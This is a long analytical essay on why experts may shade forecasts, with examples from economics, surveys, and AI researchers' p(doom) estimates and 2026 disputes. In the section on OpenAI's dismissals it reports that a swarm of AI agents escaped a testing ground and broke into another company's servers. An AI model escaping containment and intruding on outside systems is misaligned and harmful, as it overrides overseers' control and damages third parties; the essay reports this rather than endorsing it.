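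*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models the effects of such prizes. Its forecasters all have the same information and agree on the probabilities. Clients who rely heavily on forecasts monitor accuracy closely, but occasional clients go to whoever did best last time.

This example applies their reasoning to invented numbers. Twenty economists agree on the probabilities in the table. Those who name the right figure split publicity worth $200,000 equally.

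| Growth next year | Probability | Expected prize for the only economist who forecasts it | Number who end up forecasting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | $10,000 | 1 |
| 1% | 20% | $40,000 | 4 |
| 2% | 50% | $100,000 | 10 |
| 3% | 20% | $40,000 | 4 |
| 4% | 5% | $10,000 | 1 |

The honest forecast is 2%. But if all twenty economists say 2%, each has a 50% chance of winning a twentieth of the prize, so each expects $5,000. An economist who switches to 3% has only a 20% chance of being right but would keep the whole prize, so she expects $40,000. Others switch too, until they reach the numbers in the last column, where every forecast has the same expected winnings of $10,000.

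The economist who says 4% believes there is a 95% chance that she is wrong. She expects to miss by 2 points on average, whereas she would expect to miss by 0.6 points if she said 2%. She says 4% anyway because she would gain much more from being the only one who is right than from being close.

Someone who read the twenty forecasts would conclude that the economists disagree, although they agree completely. The average forecast is still 2%, so it is a good guide to what they believe, even though half of the individual forecasts are not.

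An employer can discourage this by cutting an economist's pay in proportion to the square of her error. Switching from 2% to 3% adds 1 to her expected squared error and $35,000 to her expected prize, so the employer would have to cut her pay by at least $35,000 per unit of squared error to keep all twenty economists at 2%.

Forecasters who have different information also gain from exaggerating. In a contest that Ottaviani and Sorensen analysed, an honest forecast has the best chance of winning, but moving slightly away from it hardly reduces that chance and noticeably reduces the number of people who would share the prize. The economist whose research pointed to 4% when the consensus was 2% would now say more than 3%. If a forecaster wants both to look competent and to win, the two pressures can cancel out, so that she forecasts honestly.

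If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to reward the one forecaster who had predicted it. But Laster and colleagues also describe a reward that doesn't depend on being right. A journalist who wants a range of opinion will call a well-known pessimist and a well-known optimist, so an economist can get regular publicity by always being one or the other. They call this the "Rolodex hypothesis", after the card index that journalists used to keep on their desks. The same strategy could work just as well for someone who always gives a p(doom) of 90%, or of zero.

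### What named forecasts show

To test their model, Laster and colleagues used 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth that 129 firms sent to the Blue Chip newsletter between 1976 and 1995. The model predicts that economists at industrial corporations will stay near the consensus, because their employers use forecasts mainly for their own planning. It predicts that independent forecasters will stray furthest, because they have to attract clients. On average, the corporate economists were 0.37 percentage points from the consensus and the independent forecasters were 0.82 points from it. The independent forecasters also made larger errors. The type of employer had almost no bearing on whether a forecast was above or below the consensus.

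The pattern fits the theory, but people with unusual opinions may also be more likely to set up on their own. Following the same people over time helps to separate these explanations. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that economists' forecasts became more radical and less accurate as they grew older and better established. According to the University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996), the study covered 118 economists and 15 computer models in *Business Week*'s surveys from 1971 to 1992. For every ten years of experience, growth forecasts moved another 0.22 points away from the consensus, which is a lot when growth is often 2% or 3%.

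Economists who stayed with one employer changed little over their careers, while 11 people who founded consultancies named after themselves became much bolder, so age itself probably wasn't what made forecasters bolder. Lamont argued that owners want publicity more than employees do, and that radical forecasts bring it. But the sample of founders is small, and some of them may have left their old employers because their opinions were changing.

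Later evidence supports the finding about owners but not the one about age. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, studied a *Wall Street Journal* survey that prints each economist's name and employer. Between 1982 and 2002, economists whose firms bore their names made interest-rate forecasts that were 0.13 to 0.22 percentage points further from the average than others' forecasts. Their forecasts of the dollar's value were 1.7 yen further from the average. But as economists gained experience, their forecasts moved slightly closer to the average, by about 0.04 percentage points over ten years for interest rates.

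When Mitchell and Pearce allowed for each economist's usual boldness, the differences between types of employer were no longer statistically significant. Few of the economists ever moved from one type to another, so it's impossible to tell from the data whether the job makes people bolder or attracts those who already are.

Employers' interests may affect the direction of a forecast as well as its boldness. Takatoshi Ito found that forecasters at Japanese exporting companies tended to predict a weaker yen, which would help exporters, while those at importing companies tended to predict a stronger one. Ito called this wishful thinking, and it may have been sincere, like partisan voters' belief in conclusions that suit them. Among stock-market analysts, Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik found that optimists had more successful careers than equally accurate pessimists. Honest optimists would benefit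 from this as much as strategic ones, so a profession can fill with optimists even if nobody misstates a belief.

### Named and anonymous panels compared

Every quarter, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia collects forecasts from about 40 economists for its Survey of Professional Forecasters and publishes them under code numbers. The bank hoped that anonymity would encourage people to report what they really believe, including extreme views they might hesitate to defend in public. Dean Croushore, who introduced the survey to the bank's readers in 1993, acknowledged that some economists thought anonymous forecasters would take less care because nobody could hold them responsible for their forecasts.

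If publicity makes experienced forecasters bolder, the effect should disappear when nobody prints their names. Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, repeated Lamont's test on the anonymous survey and got results that contradicted Lamont's. But the *Wall Street Journal* economists, who gave their names, didn't become bolder with experience either, so anonymity, though a natural explanation, may have had little to do with Stark's results.

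Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts varied more in the anonymous Philadelphia survey than in a survey with names attached. If names mainly encouraged people to stand out, one would expect the named forecasts to vary more. The result may mean that names mainly encourage people to conform, though Marinovic and colleagues suggest that the anonymous forecasters may have exaggerated more. It is hard to conclude much from the comparison, because the two panels contained different people and the anonymous forecasters may also have been more careless.

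A bigger problem is that many economists seem to send the anonymous survey the same figures they have already prepared for the public. This saves them from making a second forecast. They may also worry that the survey's editor would notice if their private and public figures differed. An anonymous survey would then record public forecasts with the names removed. The same could happen with forecasts about AI. A researcher who has told an interviewer 20% will probably write 20% in an anonymous questionnaire, whatever she thinks.

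Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, therefore looked for signs of strategy within the anonymous forecasts. Economists in the Philadelphia survey can see the previous quarter's consensus before they make a new forecast. If an economist made full use of it, the gap between that consensus and her own previous forecast would not predict her errors. The gap did predict errors for all 15 quantities they studied. For example, suppose two economists revised their forecasts of growth three quarters ahead by the same amount, but one had been 1 point below the consensus and the other had been at it. Actual growth tended to be about 0.57 points further above the first economist's new forecast than above the second's, so the first should have moved closer to the consensus.

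For comparison, Gemmi and Valchev used forecasts that Federal Reserve staff made for internal use. The Fed publishes these only after five years, so its staff gain little from standing out. The internal forecasts showed no significant sign of the same error for 8 of the 11 quantities. The exceptions were consumer prices and two kinds of government spending. Gemmi and Valchev estimate, using a model of strategic forecasting, that economists disagree 20% to 80% less than their published forecasts suggest.

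Honest overconfidence could produce much the same errors. An economist who thinks too highly of her own research will give too little weight to everyone else's. Gemmi and Valchev point out that forecasters neglected the consensus even more than they neglected the latest official figures, which fits a wish to be different. They also argue that overconfidence should affect the Fed's staff. That argument is weaker, because many economists produce the Fed's forecast together, and combining their views may remove much of their individual overconfidence.

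None of these studies randomly assigned economists to give or withhold their names. The evidence that reputation affects forecasts is fairly good, especially for people who run their own firms, but it doesn't show how much a given economist would change her forecast if nobody knew it was hers.

### The size of social desirability bias in surveys

Survey researchers have more direct evidence on anonymity. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) pooled thirty years of list experiments, in which people reveal only how many statements on a list they agree with, and compared the results with answers to direct questions on the same sensitive topics. The difference was typically smaller than 10 percentage points, and about zero on some topics.

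This figure refers to the share of people who give an answer, not to the size of a probability. If 40% of researchers admit to a p(doom) above 10% when asked directly, a bias of 5 points would mean the true share is 35% or 45%. Most of the direct questions also came from ordinary surveys, which don't publish people's names. Someone who speaks on stage may shade her answer more.

Blair and colleagues also list four conditions for a person to shade an answer. She must have in mind somebody whose opinion matters to her, think that this person could learn her answer, believe she knows which answer they prefer, and expect to be worse off if she gives a different one. A doctoral student might lower her p(doom) because she fears that her supervisor finds the subject silly, and an employee of a safety organisation might raise hers for fear of looking complacent.

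Another way to protect people is *randomised response*, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. It uses chance to hide what any one person thinks. Suppose 1,000 researchers at an AI company get the question "Do you put the chance that AI causes human extinction above 10%?" In one common version, each researcher privately rolls a die. She answers "yes" on a 1, "no" on a 6, and truthfully on any other number.

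Suppose 30% of the researchers would truthfully say yes. About 167 of the 1,000 roll a 1 and say yes because of the die. About 667 roll a number from 2 to 5, and 30% of them, about 200, say yes because it is true. The survey records about 367 yeses. The analyst knows the odds of each roll, and so can subtract the 167 and divide the remaining 200 by 667 to recover the 30%.

The die gives everyone an imperfect excuse. A manager who knew that 30% of the staff held this view and saw that one researcher had said yes should think there is a 68% chance that she holds it. Letting the die determine more of the answers would protect her better but make the estimate less precise. Even this version of the survey needs about two and a half times as many people as a direct question for the same precision.

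People also have to follow the rules. Someone who rolls a 1 may not want to say "yes" to something she doesn't believe. If a fifth of those who rolled a 1 said "no" instead, the estimate would fall from 30% to 25%, and fewer researchers would appear to be worried.

### A test of names for AI risk

Comparing the p(doom) figures that famous people give with the medians from anonymous surveys is an unreliable way to measure the effect of names, because the two could be far apart even if nobody ever changed a number for an audience. For example, 1,000 researchers might each give the same figure in public and in private, with a median of 5%. If a journalist who wants a lively debate invites one who says 60% and another who says 0.1%, the public will hear extreme figures because of whom the journalist chose.

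Famous people and survey respondents may also have different events in mind, and famous people have usually thought about the subject for longer. Comparing public and anonymous estimates from the same person is better, but she may just repeat her public estimate.

A random experiment would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could invite people who have recently published at the main AI conferences and ask all of them the same question, such as the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Chance would decide which of three groups each person joined:

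- people who answer without giving a name, on a form that the researchers cannot trace
- people whose names and answers go to the other participants
- people whose names and answers go on a public web page and to journalists

The study needs two audiences, colleagues and journalists, because they may want different things. Colleagues might think less of a forecaster who reports an unusual probability, while journalists might call her. The researchers would have to publish the names as promised, since respondents who doubted the promise would answer as if they were anonymous.

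Everyone should agree to all three possibilities before learning which group they are in. Otherwise people with embarrassing answers could drop out of the named groups, and the groups' answers would differ even if nobody had changed theirs. But the people most afraid of publicity won't take part, so the experiment would probably underestimate the effect of names on the whole profession. The researchers should also leave out people who have already given a p(doom) in public, or analyse them separately.

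The average answer would be a poor measure of the effect, because some people may raise their numbers while others lower them. The share of people who answer 10% or more would show whether researchers as a group sound more or less worried when their names are attached. The share who answer between 2% and 10% would show whether attaching names moves answers towards the middle, as fear of looking incompetent should, or away from it, as a wish for attention should. As with honesty requests, the people running the study would also need to group participants beforehand by employer and by whether they want a slowdown.

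In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 47% of those who got the most common extinction question gave a probability of 10% or more. If attaching names lowered this share to 37%, the experiment would need about 380 people in each of its three groups, or about 1,140 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual level of statistical significance. It would need about twice as many to detect the same drop separately among people who want a slowdown and people who don't.

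A shift of 5 points may be more realistic, given how small the bias usually is in list experiments. Detecting that would take about 1,550 people per group, or about 4,650 for three groups. That is far more than the 2,778 who took part in the AI Impacts survey, so researchers with a limited budget might have to drop one of the two audiences.

People may take more care when their names are on their answers, as the economists who criticised the Philadelphia survey feared, so a difference between the named and anonymous answers would not by itself show that the anonymous ones were honest. The researchers could check this by adding a few questions that can be scored later, such as how well AI systems will do on a particular test in a year. If the named groups forecast these more accurately, extra thought may explain some of the difference in the extinction figures. If not, concern for their reputation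 would be the likelier explanation.

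## What AI researchers believe about their colleagues' beliefs

A researcher who wonders how colleagues will react to her p(doom) has to guess what they think, and she may guess wrong. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey that measured how well people make such guesses in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. A team led from New York University ran the survey, called the NLP Community Metasurvey, in May and June 2022. Respondents said whether they agreed with 32 statements about their field, then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree.

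### What language researchers guessed in 2022

The team advertised on Twitter, by email and at a conference, and promised $10 to charity for each person who took part. Of the 480 people who finished, 327 had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues in the past three years, and the results cover only them. They were about 5% of the 6,323 researchers who qualified. The sample had too many Americans (58%, compared with 35% of the field's professional association) and probably too many Twitter users.

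Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. The team left out a neutral option to make people take a side. Respondents could also answer that a statement was ill-posed or that they knew too little, and the percentages exclude those answers. For the guesses, people picked one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and the team averaged the midpoints. The figures below come from the conference version that Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) published under the same title.

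| Statement, shortened | Average guess | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% |
| Understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority for the field | 56% | 58% |
| AI could change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
| Bigger versions of existing methods will solve practically any important problem in NLP | 47% | 17% |
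| The field should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 53% | 82% |

The average guess missed by about 12 points across all 32 statements, but by only 1 point on catastrophe. The guess on catastrophe should have been much less accurate if worried researchers had wrongly thought they were almost alone, or if everyone had overestimated how worried their colleagues were.

But the respondents may not have known much about their colleagues' fears in particular. Average guesses for the 32 statements ranged only from 35% to 73%, while actual agreement ranged from 17% to 89%. This is what we would expect if people guess near the middle when they are unsure. Seven statements had between 30% and 45% agreement. For six of them, on topics as different as government regulation and the design of models, the average guess was between 35% and 38%. People may have recognised the nuclear-war statement only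 as a minority view and guessed about the same percentage as they did for most minority views.

An accurate average can also hide many inaccurate guesses. On whether governments should regulate NLP, the average guess was 35% and actual agreement was 41%, but 31% of respondents guessed that fewer than a fifth would agree. More confident respondents were not more accurate. Those who were completely confident in their guesses missed by 20.9 points on average, while those who were slightly confident, the most accurate group, missed by 18.5.

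The wording of the catastrophe statement probably lowered agreement. Some respondents objected that all-out nuclear war was far too strong a comparison and said they would have agreed with a milder one. Others disliked the suggestion that AI makes "decisions". Michael and colleagues think the answers reflect something between belief and signalling, since people may agree with a statement because they identify with the camp that usually makes it.

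The survey took place in 2022, several months before the release of ChatGPT. Researchers' fears may have changed a great deal since then, and they may not have updated their guesses about one another.

### Misjudging colleagues and misstating one's own view

People often confuse pluralistic ignorance (misjudging what others think) with preference falsification (misstating one's own view), a term from the economist Timur Kuran. When people misstate their views, others can misjudge what they think, but either can happen without the other.

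If nobody in a laboratory discusses extinction, everyone there may assume that the others are unworried, even though nobody has said anything false. Staff at another laboratory may tell visitors that they are unworried while knowing from private conversations that most of their colleagues are as frightened as they are.

It takes at least three measurements to tell these cases apart. The table shows four invented laboratories. In each, 40% of the staff privately put the chance of extinction above 10%.

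| Laboratory | Privately above 10% | Would say so if a journalist asked | Average guess at the private share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Misstatement only | 40% | 15% | 40% |
| Misjudgement only | 40% | 40% | 15% |
| Both | 40% | 15% | 15% |

The Metasurvey could not have distinguished the top two laboratories. Its respondents guessed how colleagues would answer the survey, and those answers could differ from what the colleagues believed or would tell a journalist. If everyone in the second laboratory trusted the survey, 40% would have agreed with the statement and their colleagues would have guessed 40%. If nobody trusted it, 15% would have agreed and their colleagues, knowing about the distrust, would have guessed 15%, so the guesses would match the answers in either case.

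On average, researchers estimated their colleagues' views on catastrophe accurately. This is therefore modest evidence against pluralistic ignorance in 2022, but almost no evidence about whether anyone was hiding a belief.

### How far Americans misjudge support for climate policy

Misjudgements of this kind can be very large. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 American adults to estimate what percentage of the country worried about climate change and what percentage supported each of four policies. They compared the estimates with national polls from the same year that used the same survey company and policy descriptions.

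About 66% of Americans were at least somewhat worried about climate change, but the average estimate of that share was 43%. A carbon tax on fossil-fuel companies had 67% support, and the average estimate was 37%. Building wind and solar plants on public land had 80% support, and the average estimate was 43%. Depending on the item, 79% to 88% of the sample guessed too low.

Caution about extreme answers cannot explain these results, though it might explain some of the gaps in the NLP survey. Unsure people who stay near the middle should guess between 50% and the truth. The average American guessed below 50% on every item, so most people mistook a majority view for a minority one, and answering 50% each time would have been more accurate.

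One possible cause is that people expect others to agree with them. Republicans, who support these policies less, gave estimates 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats did. But Democrats also guessed far too low, so this can account for only part of the error. People who lived in more conservative states or followed conservative news made larger errors, though it is hard to tell from a single survey whether the news caused them. Sparkman and colleagues also mention evidence that people's beliefs about public opinion can lag decades behind actual opinion, especially when opinion has changed and policy has not.

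The true gap may be smaller than the polls imply. Some people who tell a pollster they support a carbon tax might vote against one that raised their own bills, and Americans who guessed 37% may have had firmer support in mind. But the guesses about worry were also more than 20 points too low, and worry involves no expense.

This study's results could arise even if everyone answered honestly. People can misjudge national opinion because they rarely discuss carbon taxes with strangers, or because news programmes give opponents too much time. The misjudgement may still encourage silence, since people who think they are in a minority are less likely to raise a subject.

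If AI researchers' fears have grown quickly since 2022, their guesses about one another's fears could have lagged behind and now be as far off as Americans' guesses about each other's views on climate policy. Repeating the Metasurvey's questions on AGI and catastrophe would show whether this has happened.

### How one person's candour spreads or fails to spread

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran proposed a theory of how hidden opinions become public. In his theory, people deciding what to say in public weigh others' reactions against the discomfort of misrepresenting themselves. The reactions become milder as more people speak up, so each person has a *threshold*, the number of others who must speak before she will.

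Suppose the only person in a group to admit a fear loses 10 units of standing, and each colleague who has already admitted it reduces that loss by 1. Someone who dislikes keeping quiet as much as losing 7 units will speak once three others have, so her threshold is three.

Suppose ten researchers all privately put the chance of extinction above 10% but keep quiet about it. One of them is about to leave for another job, so she has little to lose and gives her estimate in a meeting. Whether any of the other nine then speak up depends on their thresholds, meaning how many colleagues each needs to hear from first.

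| Thresholds of the other nine | What happens after she speaks | Total who speak |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | Each new speaker brings in the next | 10 |
| 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | Nobody follows | 1 |
| 1, 2, 2, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9 | Three follow, then it stops | 4 |

The first two groups differ in a single person, who wants two others to speak first instead of one. The groups' private beliefs are identical, and before the meeting an observer would see ten silent people in each. Afterwards the observer would probably conclude that the first group had been terrified and that the second had one eccentric. Kuran used a ten-person example of this kind in 1991 to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many who took part.

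In the second group, any two people who spoke on the same day would have set off the whole cascade. This is one reason to organise open letters, which let people speak at the same time so nobody has to go first.

A threatening event has the opposite effect. If management punished someone for speaking and each of the nine then wanted one more companion than before, the first group's thresholds would run from 2 to 10, and nobody would follow the woman who spoke. The punishment could also backfire by making people angry enough to lower their thresholds.

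A cascade can also lead people to say things they don't believe. If the last two people to speak in the first group privately thought the risk was negligible, they might still claim to be worried, and to have been worried all along, because eight colleagues had already said they were. The number of people who express worry after a cascade can therefore overstate the worry in a group, just as the earlier silence understated it.

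In the autumn of 2026, one researcher's public estimate may have made another feel free to give his own. About a month after Evan Hubinger gave a figure of more than 10%, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving published *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) in *Time*, putting the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. If Hubinger's statement made Irving feel free to speak, Irving must have already held roughly this view and kept it from the public, which the timing alone can't show. Alarming news about AI could also have prompted both of them to speak, or editors may have been looking for such essays. The timing is therefore not evidence that Irving hid his belief or was afraid to state it.

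### Contracts and dismissals at OpenAI

Employees of AI companies have had more concrete reasons to stay silent. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's shares and that it would drop the terms.

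The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to give up such agreements and to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

These people had something to say and chose to say it anonymously, which is good evidence that they were afraid to speak openly. It is much weaker evidence that anyone was concealing a high p(doom), because the contracts restricted criticism of a company, and an employee could give a probability of extinction without criticising anybody. Still, someone with a lot of money at stake might prefer to avoid the whole subject.

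OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 raised the issue again. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that the company accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of a "breach of trust" and said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not explain in detail what the three had done.

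The researchers disputed this. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing ground and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

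Dent (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* that the researchers warned of a "chilling" effect on employees. They feared that the company's internal and public statements about the dismissals had damaged a culture in which people disagreed openly about safety.

The three stated their concerns in public under their own names, so there was no hidden belief for the case to reveal. They were worried about the colleagues they had left behind. Former employees are well placed to judge the mood of a company, but these three were also in a dispute with it, and their warning was a prediction they made within days of the event. Confirming it would require evidence that staff now raise fewer objections than before, or that they answer differently when their names are attached.

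The actual reason for the firings matters less here than what employees believe it was, because they go by that belief when deciding whether to object in a meeting. Whether or not OpenAI's account is accurate, an employee who doubts it may keep quiet, and one who trusts it may carry on as before. When a company gives few details, perhaps for good legal reasons, its staff have to guess the rest.

The dispute concerned sensitive information and contact with outside evaluators. It is some evidence that staff may fear the consequences of speaking about safety, but no evidence that any of them has a private p(doom) different from the one they state.

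### Mathematicians who signed letters and one who didn't

Two open letters by mathematicians in September 2026 show how hard it is to infer beliefs from a list of names. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. A week later it had more than 7,000 signatures, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). In the letter, which was not about extinction, the medallists objected to what the technology industry is doing to their subject, as Howlett explains in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*.

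On 16 September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, wrote to its president. The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* expressed "extreme concern" about the pace of AI development and said that none of the signatories had any significant involvement with AI companies. Ben Green, who announced the letter on Terence Tao's blog, wanted to answer people who dismiss talk of extinction as industry hype. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, argued that mathematicians could see the speed of progress for themselves and should say so loudly.

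Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, is a Fellow and supported the letter, but did not sign because his collaborations with the AI industry made him ineligible. Someone who counted signatures would have missed his support, even though he wasn't hiding it.

Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medallist, did not sign a letter by other medallists that described solving problems as only a tool for reaching conceptual understanding. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) replied that some mathematicians seek understanding in order to solve problems, while others solve problems in order to understand. He did not want to tell many of them, himself included, that their temperament was wrong. He agreed with much of the letter and thought that mathematics was in crisis.

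Gowers knew the social risk. He worried that mathematicians might become bitterly divided, and he pointed out that OpenAI had never paid him, hoping readers would not dismiss his views because of his contacts there. But he still published his disagreement within a week, and Tao's blog carried it too. Publishing it was the opposite of preference falsification, but we can't infer his p(doom) from it, because the letter was about another subject.

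In early September, Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for AI safety, founded by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. He did not share Tsimerman's level of concern, but joined because he did not know how worried he ought to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) admits that part of him had actively avoided thinking about the risk. He asks whether he could look his small grandson in the face if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of everyone dying within five years and did not make a big effort to reduce it. He had once avoided a book on animal rights for the same reason, having heard that nobody could read it and go on eating meat.

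Gowers was avoiding the belief itself because of what it would oblige him to do, not hiding a belief or fearing to speak. If other scientists do the same, they will sincerely give calm or vague answers even in a perfectly anonymous survey, because anonymity can't reveal a view they have never let themselves form. Paying respondents to read the arguments before answering might help them form one, although whoever chose the reading could influence the result.

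He also wrote his account from memory, after he had begun to take the risk more seriously, and people who change their minds can judge their former reasons too harshly. He may have ignored the subject mostly because he was busy, or because climate change, which he says had been his main worry until recently, seemed more urgent.

The essay includes an example of how the public can hear a distorted range of opinion without anyone misstating anything. In January 2025 Gowers, a famous mathematician, recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had asked for a well-known scientist to question him about extinction. Gowers explained why he was not very worried, but the recording was never released. He suspects that his arguments were too basic to interest Yudkowsky, and there were also problems with the sound.

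### Pressure to sound calm and pressure to sound worried

Scientists have long had reasons to play AI down. The language researcher Samuel Bowman, later one of the Metasurvey's organisers, argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that colleagues often described their results in ways that made the field look less successful than it was. They meant well and were reacting to hype, but they made many misleading or false claims about AI's limits. Someone who publicly understates what AI can do will probably sound calm about its dangers too. These researchers may have believed their own claims, since a person who hears only about failures may come to think AI is less capable than it is.

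Critics also scold people who give high numbers. After Hubinger's statement, the software engineer Bryan Cantrill called it irresponsible for technologists to spread such fear. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, agreed and objected that most people will take a percentage from a company's head of alignment science as an expert estimate. The prospect of such criticism would make some people keep quiet, but these posts are not evidence that anybody has lowered a number. Gold's argument, if it is right, also applies to a confident figure of 0.1%.

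In other circles, the pressure is probably to report higher probabilities. Gowers remarks that a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme position in some circles. There, someone who says 2% may seem to be making excuses for an AI company. Public letters can add to this pressure. Organisers of the Royal Society letter invited other mathematicians to sign in support, and a junior mathematician who sees her head of department on the list may find it easier to sign than to explain why she hasn't.

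The Metasurvey contains a hint of the same thing. 87% of respondents agreed that NLP research would have a good effect on the world, but on average they guessed that 71% would. Michael and colleagues suggest that pessimists may be overrepresented in public discussion. This is weak evidence, because respondents usually underestimated how many people held popular opinions, and 71% was one of their highest guesses. Optimism also didn't rule out fear, since about 23% of respondents expected the field to do good overall but thought a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war was plausible.

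Kuran's mechanism can hide low estimates of AI risk just as well as high ones. Ten employees of an organisation that campaigns against AI might all privately think the risk is 2% but say 30%, each waiting for somebody else to go first. Whoever did might upset donors as well as colleagues. A journalist who interviewed all ten would report a consensus at 30%. An anonymous survey would miss the discrepancy if it covered only scientists at AI companies, where people usually look for hidden fear.

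## Geoffrey Hinton's two numbers and the published lists of p(doom) figures

Some speakers openly hold two figures for the same risk. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Journalists usually report that he puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10–20%. But he said in a recorded question-and-answer session with the AI evaluator METR in June 2024 that he actually thought the risk was more than 50%.

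He immediately explained that he doesn't usually say so because other people think the risk is lower, and a plausible figure that took in the views of everybody he knew would be about 10–20%. He was talking about what he calls the existential threat, and he gave no deadline. A year later he told the podcaster Steven Bartlett that by this phrase he means AI becoming far smarter than people and deciding that it doesn't need them. In the same interview, which The Singju Post transcribed, he said that nobody knows how large this risk is.

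### What Hinton has said since 2023

Hinton's answers have covered several different events. In March 2023 a CBS interviewer asked him for the probability of AI wiping out humanity. According to *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, he laughed, said it was between "naught percent and 100 percent", and added only that it was "not inconceivable". In June 2024 BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that he saw a 50-50 chance of AI outsmarting humanity. In April 2025 he told CBS that he agreed with Elon Musk on a 10–20% chance of AI taking over, but TechSpot also quotes him calling this "just a wild guess". Digital Watch's session summary, *Are we creating alien beings?*, reports that he put the chance of catastrophic outcomes within 20 years at 20%.

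On 9 September 2026 the BBC asked Hinton whether he agreed with Evan Hubinger that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. He answered that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" but that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) quotes this answer, but its summary describes him as endorsing "over 10%". The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), adds that he thought it would be silly to say 1%. He also said he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now expects it in perhaps ten or fewer.

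Hinton's estimate of the risk appears to have risen when the deadlines are considered, although the percentages alone look roughly unchanged or slightly lower. The campaign group PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, describes his usual figure in its *List of p(doom) values* as the chance of extinction within 30 years if nobody regulates AI. If the risk were the same every year, 10–20% over 30 years would come to only 3.5–7% over ten, so 10% within a decade is a clear increase. The 20% over 20 years comes to 10.6% over ten, almost exactly what he told the BBC. The risk is unlikely to be the same every year, but even a rough conversion is better than comparing the percentages directly.

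In October 2026 Hinton replied in the *Guardian* to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who had called the 10–20% figure "not grounded on science" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Hinton said he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing. Nobody would board a bus with a 2% chance of crashing either, so the exact number hardly matters for Hinton's purpose, which fits with his calling it a guess.

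Huang had called such forecasts hurtful and demanded an end to them (the headline of Scribner (2026), *Enough predictions*, quotes him). But he had also made one himself, saying that there is "a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday (Hong (2026), *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). His objection to Hinton's figure applies even more strongly to his own, since a probability of zero leaves no room for error.

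### A personal impression and an adjusted estimate

Hinton's explanation to METR fits well with a distinction forecasters make between an *independent impression* and an *all-things-considered* estimate. Suppose a woman guesses that a jar holds 500 sweets, then learns that three friends who looked just as carefully all guessed 200. The jar still looks like 500 to her, and that is her independent impression. If there were a prize for the closest answer, she would be wise to write down a lower number, which would be her all-things-considered estimate.

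Averaging can easily bring Hinton's 50% down to his public range. Suppose he starts at 50% and three hypothetical colleagues each say 5%.

- The arithmetic mean is (50 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 4, or about 16%.
- The geometric mean of odds takes a few more steps. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 50% becomes 1 and 5% becomes 5/95, or 0.053. Multiplying the four odds together gives 0.000146, and the fourth root of that is 0.11. Turned back into a probability, this is 0.11/1.11, or about 10%.

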